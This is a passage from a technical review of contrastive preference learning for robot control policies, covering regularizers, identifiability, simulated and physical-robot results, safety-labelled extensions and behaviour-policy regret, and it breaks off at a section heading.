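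*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) argues that DPO's derivation doesn't extend to several turns, because the normalizing sum $Z(s)$ depends on the state and a different sum remains for each turn. This is true if one applies the one-step formula to every turn. But the derivation in *From r to Q* includes the value of the next state in $Q^*$, so the intermediate values cancel, as they do in deterministic regret. If raters judge by regret, these values never enter the formula.

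Luck is harder to remove. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and reading the result. Their loss is the multi-step one without discounting, and it counts only the text the model wrote, not the program's output. They show that this loss is correct for summed rewards if the history determines each result, which is usually true when a computer runs code. It is biased if the replies are random, as when another person takes part in the conversation. They suggest estimating the effect of luck with a separate value network, but point out that this would blur the difference between direct methods and ordinary reinforcement learning.

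The reward and regret justifications differ most clearly when raters compare unfinished work. Two partial solutions usually end in different states, and regret accounts for the value of what remains to be done from each state, while summed rewards don't. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* similarly argues that regret naturally supports feedback on intermediate reasoning steps, which is hard to justify by reward alone. Such feedback is useful only if raters can tell whether a partial solution is likely to succeed.

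## Limited data and actions the comparisons never show

CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy when it has unlimited comparisons. But a real dataset covers only a small part of what an agent could do, so many policies can fit the raters' answers equally well. Some of these policies mostly take actions that don't appear in any compared segment at the current state.

### Many policies with the same loss

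Hejna and colleagues illustrate the problem with one state and three actions, of which raters compare only the first two. If the raters choose the first action $c_1$ times and the second $c_2$ times, the CPL loss is lowest when

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_1|s)}{\pi(a_2|s)} = \log \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

The comparisons in this condition never include the third action. If the raters choose each of the other two actions equally often, policies with probabilities [0.5, 0.5, 0] and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] both have the lowest possible loss, 0.69 per comparison, even though the second policy chooses the third action 80% of the time and nobody has judged that action.

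The general argument treats the log-probabilities of all actions in all states as one long vector, $\log \pi$. Each comparison has a matching vector $x_i$, with $\gamma^t$ for the action at step $t$ of the chosen segment, $-\gamma^t$ for the action at step $t$ of the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. The difference between the two scores is then $\alpha\, x_i \cdot \log \pi$. If the matrix $X$ has these vectors as its rows, any change $u$ to the log-probabilities with

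$$Xu = 0$$

leaves every score difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes make up the null space of $X$. The new numbers must still add up to a valid policy, so unseen actions have to absorb the spare probability or supply what is missing.

The null space is usually large. A policy for a task with 12 states and 5 actions has 48 independent numbers. Ten comparisons fix at most ten combinations of them, which leaves at least 38 free. A robot arm has continuous actions, so almost every action is unseen in every state. If the robot takes an unseen action, it may end up in a state the recordings don't cover, where the comparisons give even less guidance.

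### Giving the rejected segment less weight

Hejna and colleagues' main remedy multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\pi) = -\sum \log \text{logistic}\left(u_\pi(\sigma^+) - \lambda\, u_\pi(\sigma^-)\right).$$

They call this a bias regularizer. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss of a one-step comparison is $\log\left(1 + \sqrt{\pi(a^-|s)}\,/\,\pi(a^+|s)\right)$. The two policies above now have losses of 0.88 and 1.43, so training favours the one that stays with the compared actions. The regularizer adds caution but no information about the third action, which might be the best.

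One can see why it works by splitting the regularized score difference in two:

$$u_\pi(\sigma^+) - \lambda u_\pi(\sigma^-) = \left[u_\pi(\sigma^+) - u_\pi(\sigma^-)\right] + (1-\lambda)\, u_\pi(\sigma^-).$$

The first part is the ordinary CPL difference, and the second part rises when the recorded actions become more probable. So if two policies have the same ordinary difference, the one that makes both segments more probable has the lower loss.

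Hejna and colleagues prove a slightly different proposition. For a fixed policy, if two comparisons have the same ordinary loss, the regularized loss is lower for the one whose chosen segment is more probable under that policy. This breaks ties, but it doesn't guarantee that training ends with a policy that favours recorded actions. If a state appears only in rejected segments, making the recorded actions there less probable still lowers the loss for any $\lambda$ above 0, and the probability they lose has to go to unseen actions.

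With $\lambda$ in the loss, exact recovery of the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed. Hejna and colleagues prove their theorem only for the loss without $\lambda$, and the proof relies on the policy matching the raters' choice probabilities. The regularized formula doesn't give proper probabilities. When two actions each have a probability of 0.5, it gives each about a 41% chance of being preferred to the other, and these add up to about 83% rather than 100%.

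The error can be large. Suppose the soft-optimal policy takes the better of two actions 80% of the time, and we have unlimited comparisons of the two from raters who follow the regret model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the regularized loss produces a policy that takes the better action 83% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, but only about 59% at $\alpha = 0.1$, the temperature in Hejna and colleagues' robot-arm experiments. At a low temperature these raters choose almost at random, so their comparisons have little effect on the policy, and the loss's incentive to make recorded actions probable dominates.

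The result also depends on how often each action appears. Suppose the soft-optimal probabilities of three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, again with $\alpha = 0.1$. Raters compare the second action with the third ten times as often as they compare the first with the second, and never compare the first with the third. CPL without the regularizer still recovers the right policy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best action ends up with a probability of about 0.06 and the second with about 0.51, however many comparisons there are. Moving $\lambda$ towards 1 as the dataset grows would reduce this error, as would having raters who seldom contradict themselves.

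### The action-distance method

Hejna and colleagues adapted the regularizer from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The method in that paper assumes only that a good policy should act more like the chosen segment than like the rejected one. It includes no assumption about whether people judge by reward or by regret.

At each recorded state, the method measures the expected distance between the policy's action and the recorded action. It averages these distances over the segment to get $d(\pi,\sigma)$, and trains the policy to make

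$$\text{logistic}\left(\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-) - d(\pi,\sigma^+)\right)$$

as large as possible. Without $\lambda$, a policy could move away from both segments by the same amount at no cost. An and colleagues added $\lambda$ to penalize this. They tested it on a simulated one-legged hopping robot and found that it mattered a great deal, although the exact value mattered less.

CPL's score can also be based on distance. In their robot-arm experiments, Hejna and colleagues used policies with a fixed spread around a mean action, and computed each log-probability as the negative squared distance between that mean and the recorded action. To see why the squaring matters, suppose an action is a single number and a rater prefers an action of 1 to an action of 0. The table gives the score difference for several mean actions, with $\alpha = 1$. A higher difference means a lower loss.

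| Mean action | Squared distance, no regularizer | Squared distance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Plain distance, no regularizer | Plain distance, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | −3.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

With squared distances and no regularizer, the loss keeps falling as the mean action moves past the preferred one, and only a limit on the robot's movements would stop it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 stops the mean at 2, which overshoots the preferred action, at 1, by the distance between the two compared actions. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the overshoot would be three times as large. With An and colleagues' unsquared distance and $\lambda$, the loss is lowest when the mean is exactly 1. This calculation covers a single comparison. In a large dataset, other comparisons at similar states can pull the policy back.

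### When preferred behaviour becomes less likely

The overshooting policy predicts the rater's choice very well, but it makes both the preferred and the rejected action less probable. The loss decreases as the gap between the two widens, even if both fall.

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, observed this in simulated robots. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The policy's exact log-probabilities are hard to compute, so they used the error in removing noise from a recorded action as a substitute, where a larger error means a less likely action. They first trained each policy to imitate recorded behaviour, then on comparisons with one of three losses.

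Without a regularizer, the policies became better at distinguishing chosen segments from rejected ones, but they assigned much lower probability to both. Performance fell sharply on all six tasks, and the success rate on one fell to zero. Adding a reference policy to the loss helped on three robot-arm tasks, but performance on three walking and running tasks still fell by 34% to 89%. Adding a penalty for departing from the recorded actions kept the probability of both chosen and rejected segments high and improved performance on every task, by 15% to 75%.

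Part of the collapse may be specific to diffusion policies. The approximation that Shan and colleagues use is accurate only while the policy stays close to its pretrained version, so a policy that drifts away also gets a worse training signal. Leaving the data is not always harmful, however. In a small two-dimensional test, a policy trained using the loss with a reference policy produced many samples outside the original data, and they had fairly high rewards. But the reward in that test increased without limit in one direction, which is seldom true of rewards for robot tasks.

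### Imitation penalties and reference policies

The penalty that worked best for Shan and colleagues is a form of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to make recorded actions probable. Hejna and colleagues tried a similar version of CPL, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right],$$

where the average runs over recorded actions and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They derived it by limiting the KL divergence from the policy that produced the data, $\mu$, to the learned policy. This divergence becomes infinite if the learned policy rules out an action that $\mu$ takes, so the penalty pushes back harder as a recorded action becomes rarer.

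A reference policy works differently because it enters the loss only through the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$. In the three-action example, halving the probabilities of both compared actions halves both ratios, so the score difference stays the same. The table compares the losses when raters choose the first two actions equally often, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Loss | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|
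| CPL | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| CPL with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| CPL with behaviour cloning, $\beta = 1$ | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| CPL with a uniform reference policy | 0.69 | 0.69 |

So the reference policy doesn't resolve the tie. Shan and colleagues make the same point about the reference-policy loss they tested against their own. In that loss, the reference adds a fixed number to each comparison and doesn't directly control how likely the recorded actions are. Hejna and colleagues combined their reference version with a bias regularizer of $\lambda = 0.75$, which separates the two policies.

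The reference version without $\lambda$ remains in use. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses it to fine-tune pretrained robot policies, and describes $\alpha$ as controlling how far the policy departs from the reference. A larger $\alpha$ does make the same answers change the ratio between the compared actions' probabilities less, but it doesn't limit how much probability goes to unseen actions.

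### Pretraining by imitation

Training usually starts from the reference policy, which may explain much of that policy's practical benefit. Hejna and colleagues also pretrained policies for ordinary CPL, using behaviour cloning on all the compared segments, both chosen and rejected. In the robot-arm tasks with positions as input, this pretraining took the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps.

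Pretraining affects which of the tied policies training reaches, but it can't change which policies are tied because it doesn't change the CPL loss. Suppose the three-action policy has one adjustable number per action and begins with equal probabilities. If the raters choose the first two actions equally often, CPL makes no change on average, and the unseen action keeps its probability of 1/3. If imitation has first moved the policy to [0.5, 0.5, 0], CPL leaves it there.

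A network that shares its parameters between states has no such guarantee, because an update for one state can change the actions in another. Pretraining helped on some of Hejna and colleagues' tasks and hurt on others. They suggest it helps when straying from the recorded behaviour is especially harmful. It could hurt because imitating every segment also teaches the policy mistakes that training on the comparisons must then remove.

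### When comparisons never conflict

If every rater chooses the first action over the second, then $c_2 = 0$ and no finite ratio between the actions' probabilities minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the second action's probability approaches zero. That action's log-probability falls without limit, and so does its advantage implied by the policy. Hejna and colleagues take this as a sign that there isn't enough data to fit the optimal policy. The raters may prefer the first action only slightly, but the data can't show this without an occasional contrary answer.

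The bias regularizer doesn't prevent this. Once the second action has a probability of exactly zero, [1, 0, 0] and [0.1, 0, 0.9] both have a loss of zero, with or without $\lambda$. The regularizer helps only while the second action's probability is above zero. For example, if that probability is 0.01, the regularized loss (with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$) is 0.10 when the first action has a probability of 0.99, and 0.69 when the first action has a probability of only 0.1.

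Behaviour cloning keeps the log-probabilities finite, but the resulting policy can still take rejected actions. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and equal weight on the two recorded actions, the best policy is [0.75, 0.25, 0], which gives probability 0.25 to an action that every rater rejected. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) avoids this by applying the imitation term only to the actions of a human expert who takes control when the agent is about to fail.

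Comparisons in robotics usually don't conflict, because raters almost never see the same pair of segments twice. A full ranking contains no contradictions either. Hejna and colleagues note that supervised methods such as CPL can easily overfit, and they report results on the assumption that an engineer can stop training before this happens.

### Adding comparisons

Another approach is to shrink the null space by creating more comparisons. An and colleagues used only 100 to 500 human judgements per task to train a network that predicts which of two whole segments a person would choose. They then used the network to label pairs from a much larger set of recordings. Early versions gave very different predictions for two nearly identical segments, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes the prediction towards 50% when two segments from the same recording largely overlap. Hejna and colleagues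 used the same procedure when they tested CPL on human comparisons.

The extra labels contain no new human judgement, and any mistakes in the predictor carry over to the policy. An and colleagues also keep only the predicted winner of each pair, so a 51% prediction has the same effect as a 99% prediction. This discards information about how strongly people prefer one segment.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* adds comparisons in states that the agent hasn't reached. When the expert takes over, the method predicts where repeating the agent's action would have led. At each of the first few predicted states, it records that the expert's correction is better than the agent's action. Using more predicted states covers more of the dangerous situations, but the expert chose the correction for the current state, so it may be wrong several steps later. The paper's bound on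 the gap between the agent and the expert contains an error term for each of these effects. In the experiments, the method predicted ten steps ahead but added comparisons for only the first four states in simulated driving, and the first six when a robot arm placed a metal ring over a peg.

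## Results in simulated robotics and later applications

CPL's recovery theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so only experiments can show how well the method works on a dataset of ordinary size. Hejna and colleagues ran the first experiments on MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot arm tasks.

### Six tasks for a robot arm

The arm had to pick an object out of a bin, press a button, open a door, open a drawer, slide a plate to a goal or sweep a puck into a hole. For each task, the team partly trained a policy, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, and recorded 2,500 episodes with random noise added to its actions. The actual success rates ranged from 16% for the button to 60% for the drawer. The team then cut random 64-step segments from the recordings.

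The dense dataset had 2,500 segments and a label for every pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse dataset had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons, so each segment appeared once. Three million pairs are too many to label by hand, but the dense labels amount to a ranking, which takes far fewer comparisons. A perfectly consistent person would need at least about 24,600 to sort the 2,500 segments, which would take about 27 hours at four seconds each.

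Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with three main alternatives:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones.
- P-IQL learns a reward and then a policy. The labels reflected regret, so its learned reward approximated the optimal advantage, which is an unusually helpful reward. The team used an implementation that had already outperformed several other methods.
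- PPO also maximizes a learned reward, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. It gathered 3.84 million extra steps of live experience, so the comparison favoured PPO. The team spent a lot of time tuning it but found it very sensitive to the weight of the penalty.

The table shows success rates in percent when the policies received positions as input and learned from dense comparisons.

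| Task | Recordings | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 83.7 | 80.0 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 83.6 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Average | 43.6 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.9 | 66.6 |

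CPL outperformed P-IQL on all six tasks and PPO on five, although it led PPO by less than one point on the door-opening task. It also outperformed, on every task, policies that imitated only the best 5% or 10% of the recorded episodes, chosen by their true reward, so it did more than identify good episodes and copy them.

Its lead was smaller in the other three settings. These are the averages over the six tasks:

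| Input and comparisons | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Positions, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

The setting in the last row is closest to that of a real robot learning from a camera and a limited number of labels, and the two methods perform about equally there. P-IQL scored slightly higher on four of the six tasks, and CPL scored higher on the other two. Each image result comes from only three training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

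### More comparisons and longer segments

Hejna and colleagues argue that dense comparisons suit CPL because they supply more informative pairs of good and bad behaviour. With positions as input, however, CPL's average was about the same for dense and sparse comparisons. Its lead over P-IQL was larger with dense comparisons mainly because P-IQL did worse on them. The sparse dataset also covered more behaviour, with eight times as many segments.

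In a cleaner test, the team used the same 5,000 segments but raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward network no longer fitted the labels. On Door Open, the network's final loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with 16. The team had tuned every method with 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings throughout, so P-IQL might have kept up with CPL if retuned. They consider the need for retuning a drawback of P-IQL, which has more parts to adjust.

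When the segments are ranked, CPL can also learn from all the pairs in a batch at once, which means 2,016 pairs for a batch of 64. Hejna and colleagues did this in their image experiments and saw a slight improvement on some tasks.

The effect of segment length is harder to isolate. A longer segment shows the rater more behaviour, but each label then covers more actions. Hejna and colleagues varied the length on Drawer Open but held the dataset at 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, so longer segments also gave the learner more recorded steps. Longer segments also require more memory in CPL. In the experiments with positions, one update used 96 pairs of 64-step segments, or 12,288 states, and doubling the length would double that number.

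### Computing costs

CPL's clearest advantage over P-IQL is its simplicity. With images and sparse comparisons, CPL completed 200,000 training steps in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 hours for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

The difference in training time depends partly on the set-up. The team used the same batch size of 6,144 images per update for every method, even those that don't need whole segments. The second stage of P-IQL, for example, can learn from single transitions. Smaller batches might have made P-IQL faster, though perhaps also less stable.

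### A simulated rater that knows the optimal values

The main limitation of these results is that no person judged the segments. Hejna and colleagues calculated the labels as follows:

1. They trained an "oracle" policy for each task with soft actor-critic, a maximum entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, until it always succeeded. They included all the recordings in its training data so that its value estimates would also be accurate for clumsy behaviour.
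2. They estimated the optimal value of a state by sampling 64 actions from the oracle's policy and averaging their $Q$ values.
3. They scored each segment by its negated deterministic regret, which requires only the rewards in the segment and the optimal values of its start and end states. The segment with the higher score won the comparison.

The simulated rater therefore follows the model that CPL assumes, apart from estimation errors, and its comparisons take into account how well an ideal policy could do from any position. The experiments show that CPL can learn good policies from such comparisons, but not that it would do as well with comparisons from people, whose choices in the delivery game matched the regret model only roughly.

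Even this rater was hard to build, because different ways of calculating its score disagreed about which segments were better. In theory, the team could also have calculated the score from $Q^* - V^*$ at each step, from the oracle's log-probabilities, or by running the oracle from the recorded states. The team chose the method that usually agreed most with the others. The identity between advantage and log-probability holds exactly only for a perfectly trained oracle, so the disagreement does not refute it. But the disagreement does show that the regret of a segment is uncertain even when engineers have the true reward and a simulator.

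The team tested each policy in 25 episodes every 5,000 training steps (2,500 with images). They averaged the success rates over eight neighbouring tests and over all training runs, then reported the highest point of the resulting curve. They used this procedure for every method, and it is stricter than picking the best point of each run separately. But finding the peak requires testing the policy on the task, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

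### Human comparisons of walking robots

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected in 2023. The comparisons covered two simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, the two-legged walker and the one-legged hopper. The "expert" datasets mix moderately good and expert behaviour, and the "replay" datasets contain behaviour from a policy that was still learning. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance. The Preference Transformer is Kim and colleagues' two-stage method, which can weight some moments of a segment more than others.

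| Dataset | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did far better than the other methods on the hopper's expert data and far worse on the walker's replay data. On average, it scored slightly higher than P-IQL and slightly lower than the Preference Transformer.

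Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker's replay comparisons may not follow the regret model. They learned from Kim and colleagues that one person had made them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible because a rule about the robot's posture, for instance, need not agree with regret, but it remains a guess until someone measures how well regret predicts the comparisons. If it is right, the walker results also show how much worse CPL can perform when raters don't judge by regret.

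To train CPL, the team used An and colleagues' predictor to label many more pairs than the 100 or 500 that humans had compared, so the results reflect both the predictor and the CPL loss. Separating their effects would require giving P-IQL the same extra labels, or comparing CPL with An and colleagues' action-distance method using the same predictor. The need for a predictor fits the criticism in *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) that CPL and other direct methods struggle when comparisons are scarce.

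### Adding safety labels

The most substantial later extension of CPL deals with safety. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (December 2025) introduced PreSA, a method in which raters say which of two segments does the task better and also mark each segment as safe or unsafe. For example, a fast drive that ends in a collision can win its comparison and still be marked unsafe.

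PreSA learns from the comparisons with the reference-policy version of the CPL loss. For the safety labels, it gives each segment the same kind of score, $\psi(\sigma)$, with a separate temperature $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, and compares this with the average score $z$ of all segments. If $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the policy "classifies" the segment correctly with probability

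$$\text{logistic}\left(y\left[\psi(\sigma) - z\right]\right).$$

Training minimizes the CPL loss while requiring this probability to be at least $\delta$ on average. With $\delta = 0.95$, a segment that just meets the threshold scores 2.94 above the average if it is safe and 2.94 below if it is unsafe. The weight on the safety term increases while the policy violates the requirement and decreases once the policy satisfies it. PreSA does not need separate reward or cost models.

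Most of the tests used 10,000 simulated comparisons per task, and the simulated rater judged by the total reward within each segment instead of by regret. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward and leads to the same optimal policy. That holds if an agent runs reinforcement learning with the advantage as its reward. CPL skips that step, so these comparisons can train it to ignore what happens after a segment ends. The tests therefore measure CPL's performance with a rater that violates its main assumption, which may have lowered its rewards.

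The table gives average reward and cost for three groups of simulated tasks, 17 tasks in all. A cost above 1 exceeds the safety limit. The second method learns models of reward and cost from the feedback before learning a policy. The third imitates only the safe episodes, which it identifies from their true costs.

| Method | SafetyGym: reward, cost | BulletGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
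|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.44 |
| Reward and cost models | 0.24, 1.50 | 0.53, 1.71 | 0.39, 1.28 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.27, 0.63 | 0.41, 0.86 | 0.20, 1.20 |

PreSA stayed within the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks. The two-stage method earned more reward but usually exceeded the limit. PreSA compared less favorably with imitating safe episodes, which stayed within the limit on 13 tasks and earned more reward than PreSA in two of the three groups.

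Raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 on a task with a circling drone reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. Longer segments also lowered the cost on this task and left the reward about the same. On a task with a rolling ball, the cost was about 0.1 when the temperature $\alpha$ was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, but 2.8 when it was 0.6, although the paper describes the method as robust to $\alpha$.

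A smaller test used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. PreSA learned from separate judgements of progress and safety, while ordinary CPL learned from comparisons of overall quality. People who didn't know which method had produced each drive judged 87% and 83% of PreSA's drives safe, compared with 80% and 73% of CPL's. They saw 10 drives per method across three training runs, so the gaps depend on only a few drives. PreSA also received more feedback, so the result is better evidence for asking about safety separately than for using a particular loss function.

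### Do other teams get the same results?

Hejna and colleagues published their code and MetaWorld datasets, so others could easily check the results. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran CPL on four of the tasks with 10,000 correct labels for each. The average success rate was 78%, slightly better than the 74% Hejna and colleagues had reported for these tasks with sparse comparisons.

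Cho and colleagues found something very different when they made new labels for all six tasks. They reused Hejna and colleagues' recordings and added new ones from a mixture of weaker and stronger policies. They built four datasets, with dense or sparse comparisons and with recordings from either similar or mixed policies. That gave 24 results for each method. CPL scored below P-IQL in 23 of them and below supervised fine-tuning in 21. With dense comparisons, the average success rates were:

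| Recordings | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| From similar policies | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 |
| From policies with 20% and 50% success | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 |

So learning from the rejected segments often gave worse policies than just imitating the preferred ones. Cho and colleagues blame CPL for ignoring which policy produced each segment. Their own method uses this information and beat CPL in 22 of the 24 cases. Another possible cause is noise in the labels, which they acknowledge may be higher because, unlike Hejna and colleagues, they did not retrain their oracle on the recordings. But all the methods used the same labels, so noise could explain CPL's low scores only if it hurt CPL more than the others. They also left the recorded episodes uncut. Because several things changed at once, the cause is uncertain, but CPL's lead in 2023 does not carry over to every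 dataset of this kind.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Luu and colleagues also replaced the human rater with Gemini, a model that interprets images and text. Their method, PLARE, shows Gemini the first, middle and last frame of two segments, with a short description such as "to open the drawer". Gemini first describes and compares the two sequences, and a second query turns its answer into a label. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours. PLARE then trains a policy with the CPL loss.

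| Task | Gemini's labels that were correct | CPL, Gemini's labels (PLARE) | Reward model, Gemini's labels | CPL, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70% | 84.9 | 67.4 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 65.5 | 65.1 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 81% | 58.7 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 70% | 70.9 | 65.2 | 85.0 |

Gemini had no access to an optimal value function and didn't calculate regret, so CPL can learn something useful from labels that don't come from its own formula, even when 20% to 30% of them are wrong. Those errors lowered CPL's score by about 2 points on Drawer Open and nearly 19 on Sweep Into, although Gemini was about equally accurate on both. Perhaps its mistakes on Sweep Into were systematic and so didn't cancel out.

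PLARE's lead over the reward-based method calls for some caution, because Luu and colleagues tuned PLARE's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, separately for each task and reported the best setting. They also say that the reward-based method, designed for online learning, probably needed more tuning. Dropping the pairs that Gemini labeled as ties helped PLARE on all four tasks. PLARE again took less time and used fewer parameters, with 0.4 hours and 0.28 million parameters on Drawer Open, against 1.3 hours and 1.42 million for the reward-based method.

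### Physical robots

Few studies have tested CPL on physical robots. The clearest test is a small one by Luu and colleagues, who used PLARE to train a Sawyer robot arm to lift a banana from a plate and to open a drawer. They recorded 100 episodes by steering the arm from a keyboard, about 60% of which succeeded, and Gemini labelled 1,000 pairs of segments. The policy controlled the arm ten times a second, using a camera image and the position, speed and state of the gripper. PLARE had higher success rates than the other three methods tested, including one that learned a reward from the same labels. The test shows that CPL can work outside a simulator, but it does not establish that CPL is reliable there, because each method had only 10 trials and the team calls the tasks relatively simple.

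Methods that learn a reward have also been used on physical robots. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used comparisons from a vision-language model to guide Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot that learned three tasks entirely through its own practice. This setting differs from CPL's because the robot could try out actions while it learned.

Much current work on robots starts from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. CPL is uncommon here too. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) name GRAPE, APO and RKO as the methods that apply preference optimization to such models and to diffusion policies. The work closest to CPL in this area is *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, which fine-tunes pretrained robot policies with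 the reference-policy version of the loss.

*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that GRAPE needs pairs of attempts made under the same conditions, which are impractical to collect in the real world. Its method instead learns from moments when a person takes over from the robot. The regret model allows comparisons between segments that start in different states, so CPL could in principle use ordinary recordings without recreating the same scene. But raters would have to judge how well each attempt went given where it started, and people in the delivery game made only about half the needed correction for the starting position.

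Some preferences don't fit a ranking. Hong and colleagues point out that grasping a mug low is no better or worse than grasping it high, because the right choice depends on what the user wants at the time. Their method learns these styles from labelled demonstrations and lets the user choose one by command. On a physical arm, it followed the requested style in 92.5% of trials, compared with 52.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. A CPL policy trained on comparisons from users with different wishes could only learn one mixture of styles, unless the state included the user's request.

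## Whether a comparison assumes optimal behaviour afterwards

When a robot grips a drawer handle, the value of that grip depends on what the robot does next. CPL scores each action as if optimal behaviour follows, whereas Cho and colleagues' policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) scores it as if the policy that produced the recording continues. PPL also gives the learner a label identifying that policy.

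Suppose the agent in the grid that tosses a coin at every step moves up from C2 to C3. If it acts optimally from there, it needs one more step, so the move has no regret. If it keeps tossing the coin, it needs two more steps on average, so the move has a regret of 1 even though no better move existed.

### Behaviour-policy regret

Let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy, the one that produced the segment. Behaviour-policy regret is the optimal value of the state minus the value of taking the action and then following $\pi_b$. It splits into two parts:

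$$V^*(s) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) = \left[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\right] + \left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\right].$$

The first part is the regret that CPL uses, $-\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$. The second is the cost of following $\pi_b$ afterwards, which Cho and colleagues express in terms of the two policies:

1. Both action values contain the same immediate reward, so they differ only from the next state onwards:

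$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s') - V^{\pi_b}(s')\right].$$

2. Suppose the agent uses $\pi_b$ for one choice in $s'$ and acts optimally after that. By the derivation of the soft-optimal policy, this costs $\alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi^*)$ in that state.
3. If the agent keeps using $\pi_b$, it also loses $Q^*(s',a') - Q^{\pi_b}(s',a')$ on average. This is the quantity from step 1, one step later.
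4. Substituting the formula into itself again and again gives a sum over all future states:

$$V^*(s) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) = -\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_b(\cdot|s_l) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\right)\right].$$

For example, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the soft-optimal policy takes some action with probability 0.8. The action leads to a final choice between three actions, which the soft-optimal policy takes with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the agent follows the soft-optimal policy there, the regret of the first action is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$. If it chooses at random, the divergence from the soft-optimal policy is 0.31 and the regret rises to 0.50. If it always takes the worst action, the regret is 2.39.

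The formula contains no reward, so a learner with access to $\pi_b$ can fit $\pi^*$ directly, as CPL does. When $\pi_b$ is soft-optimal, the second term is zero and the two scores are equal.

### Likelihood mismatch

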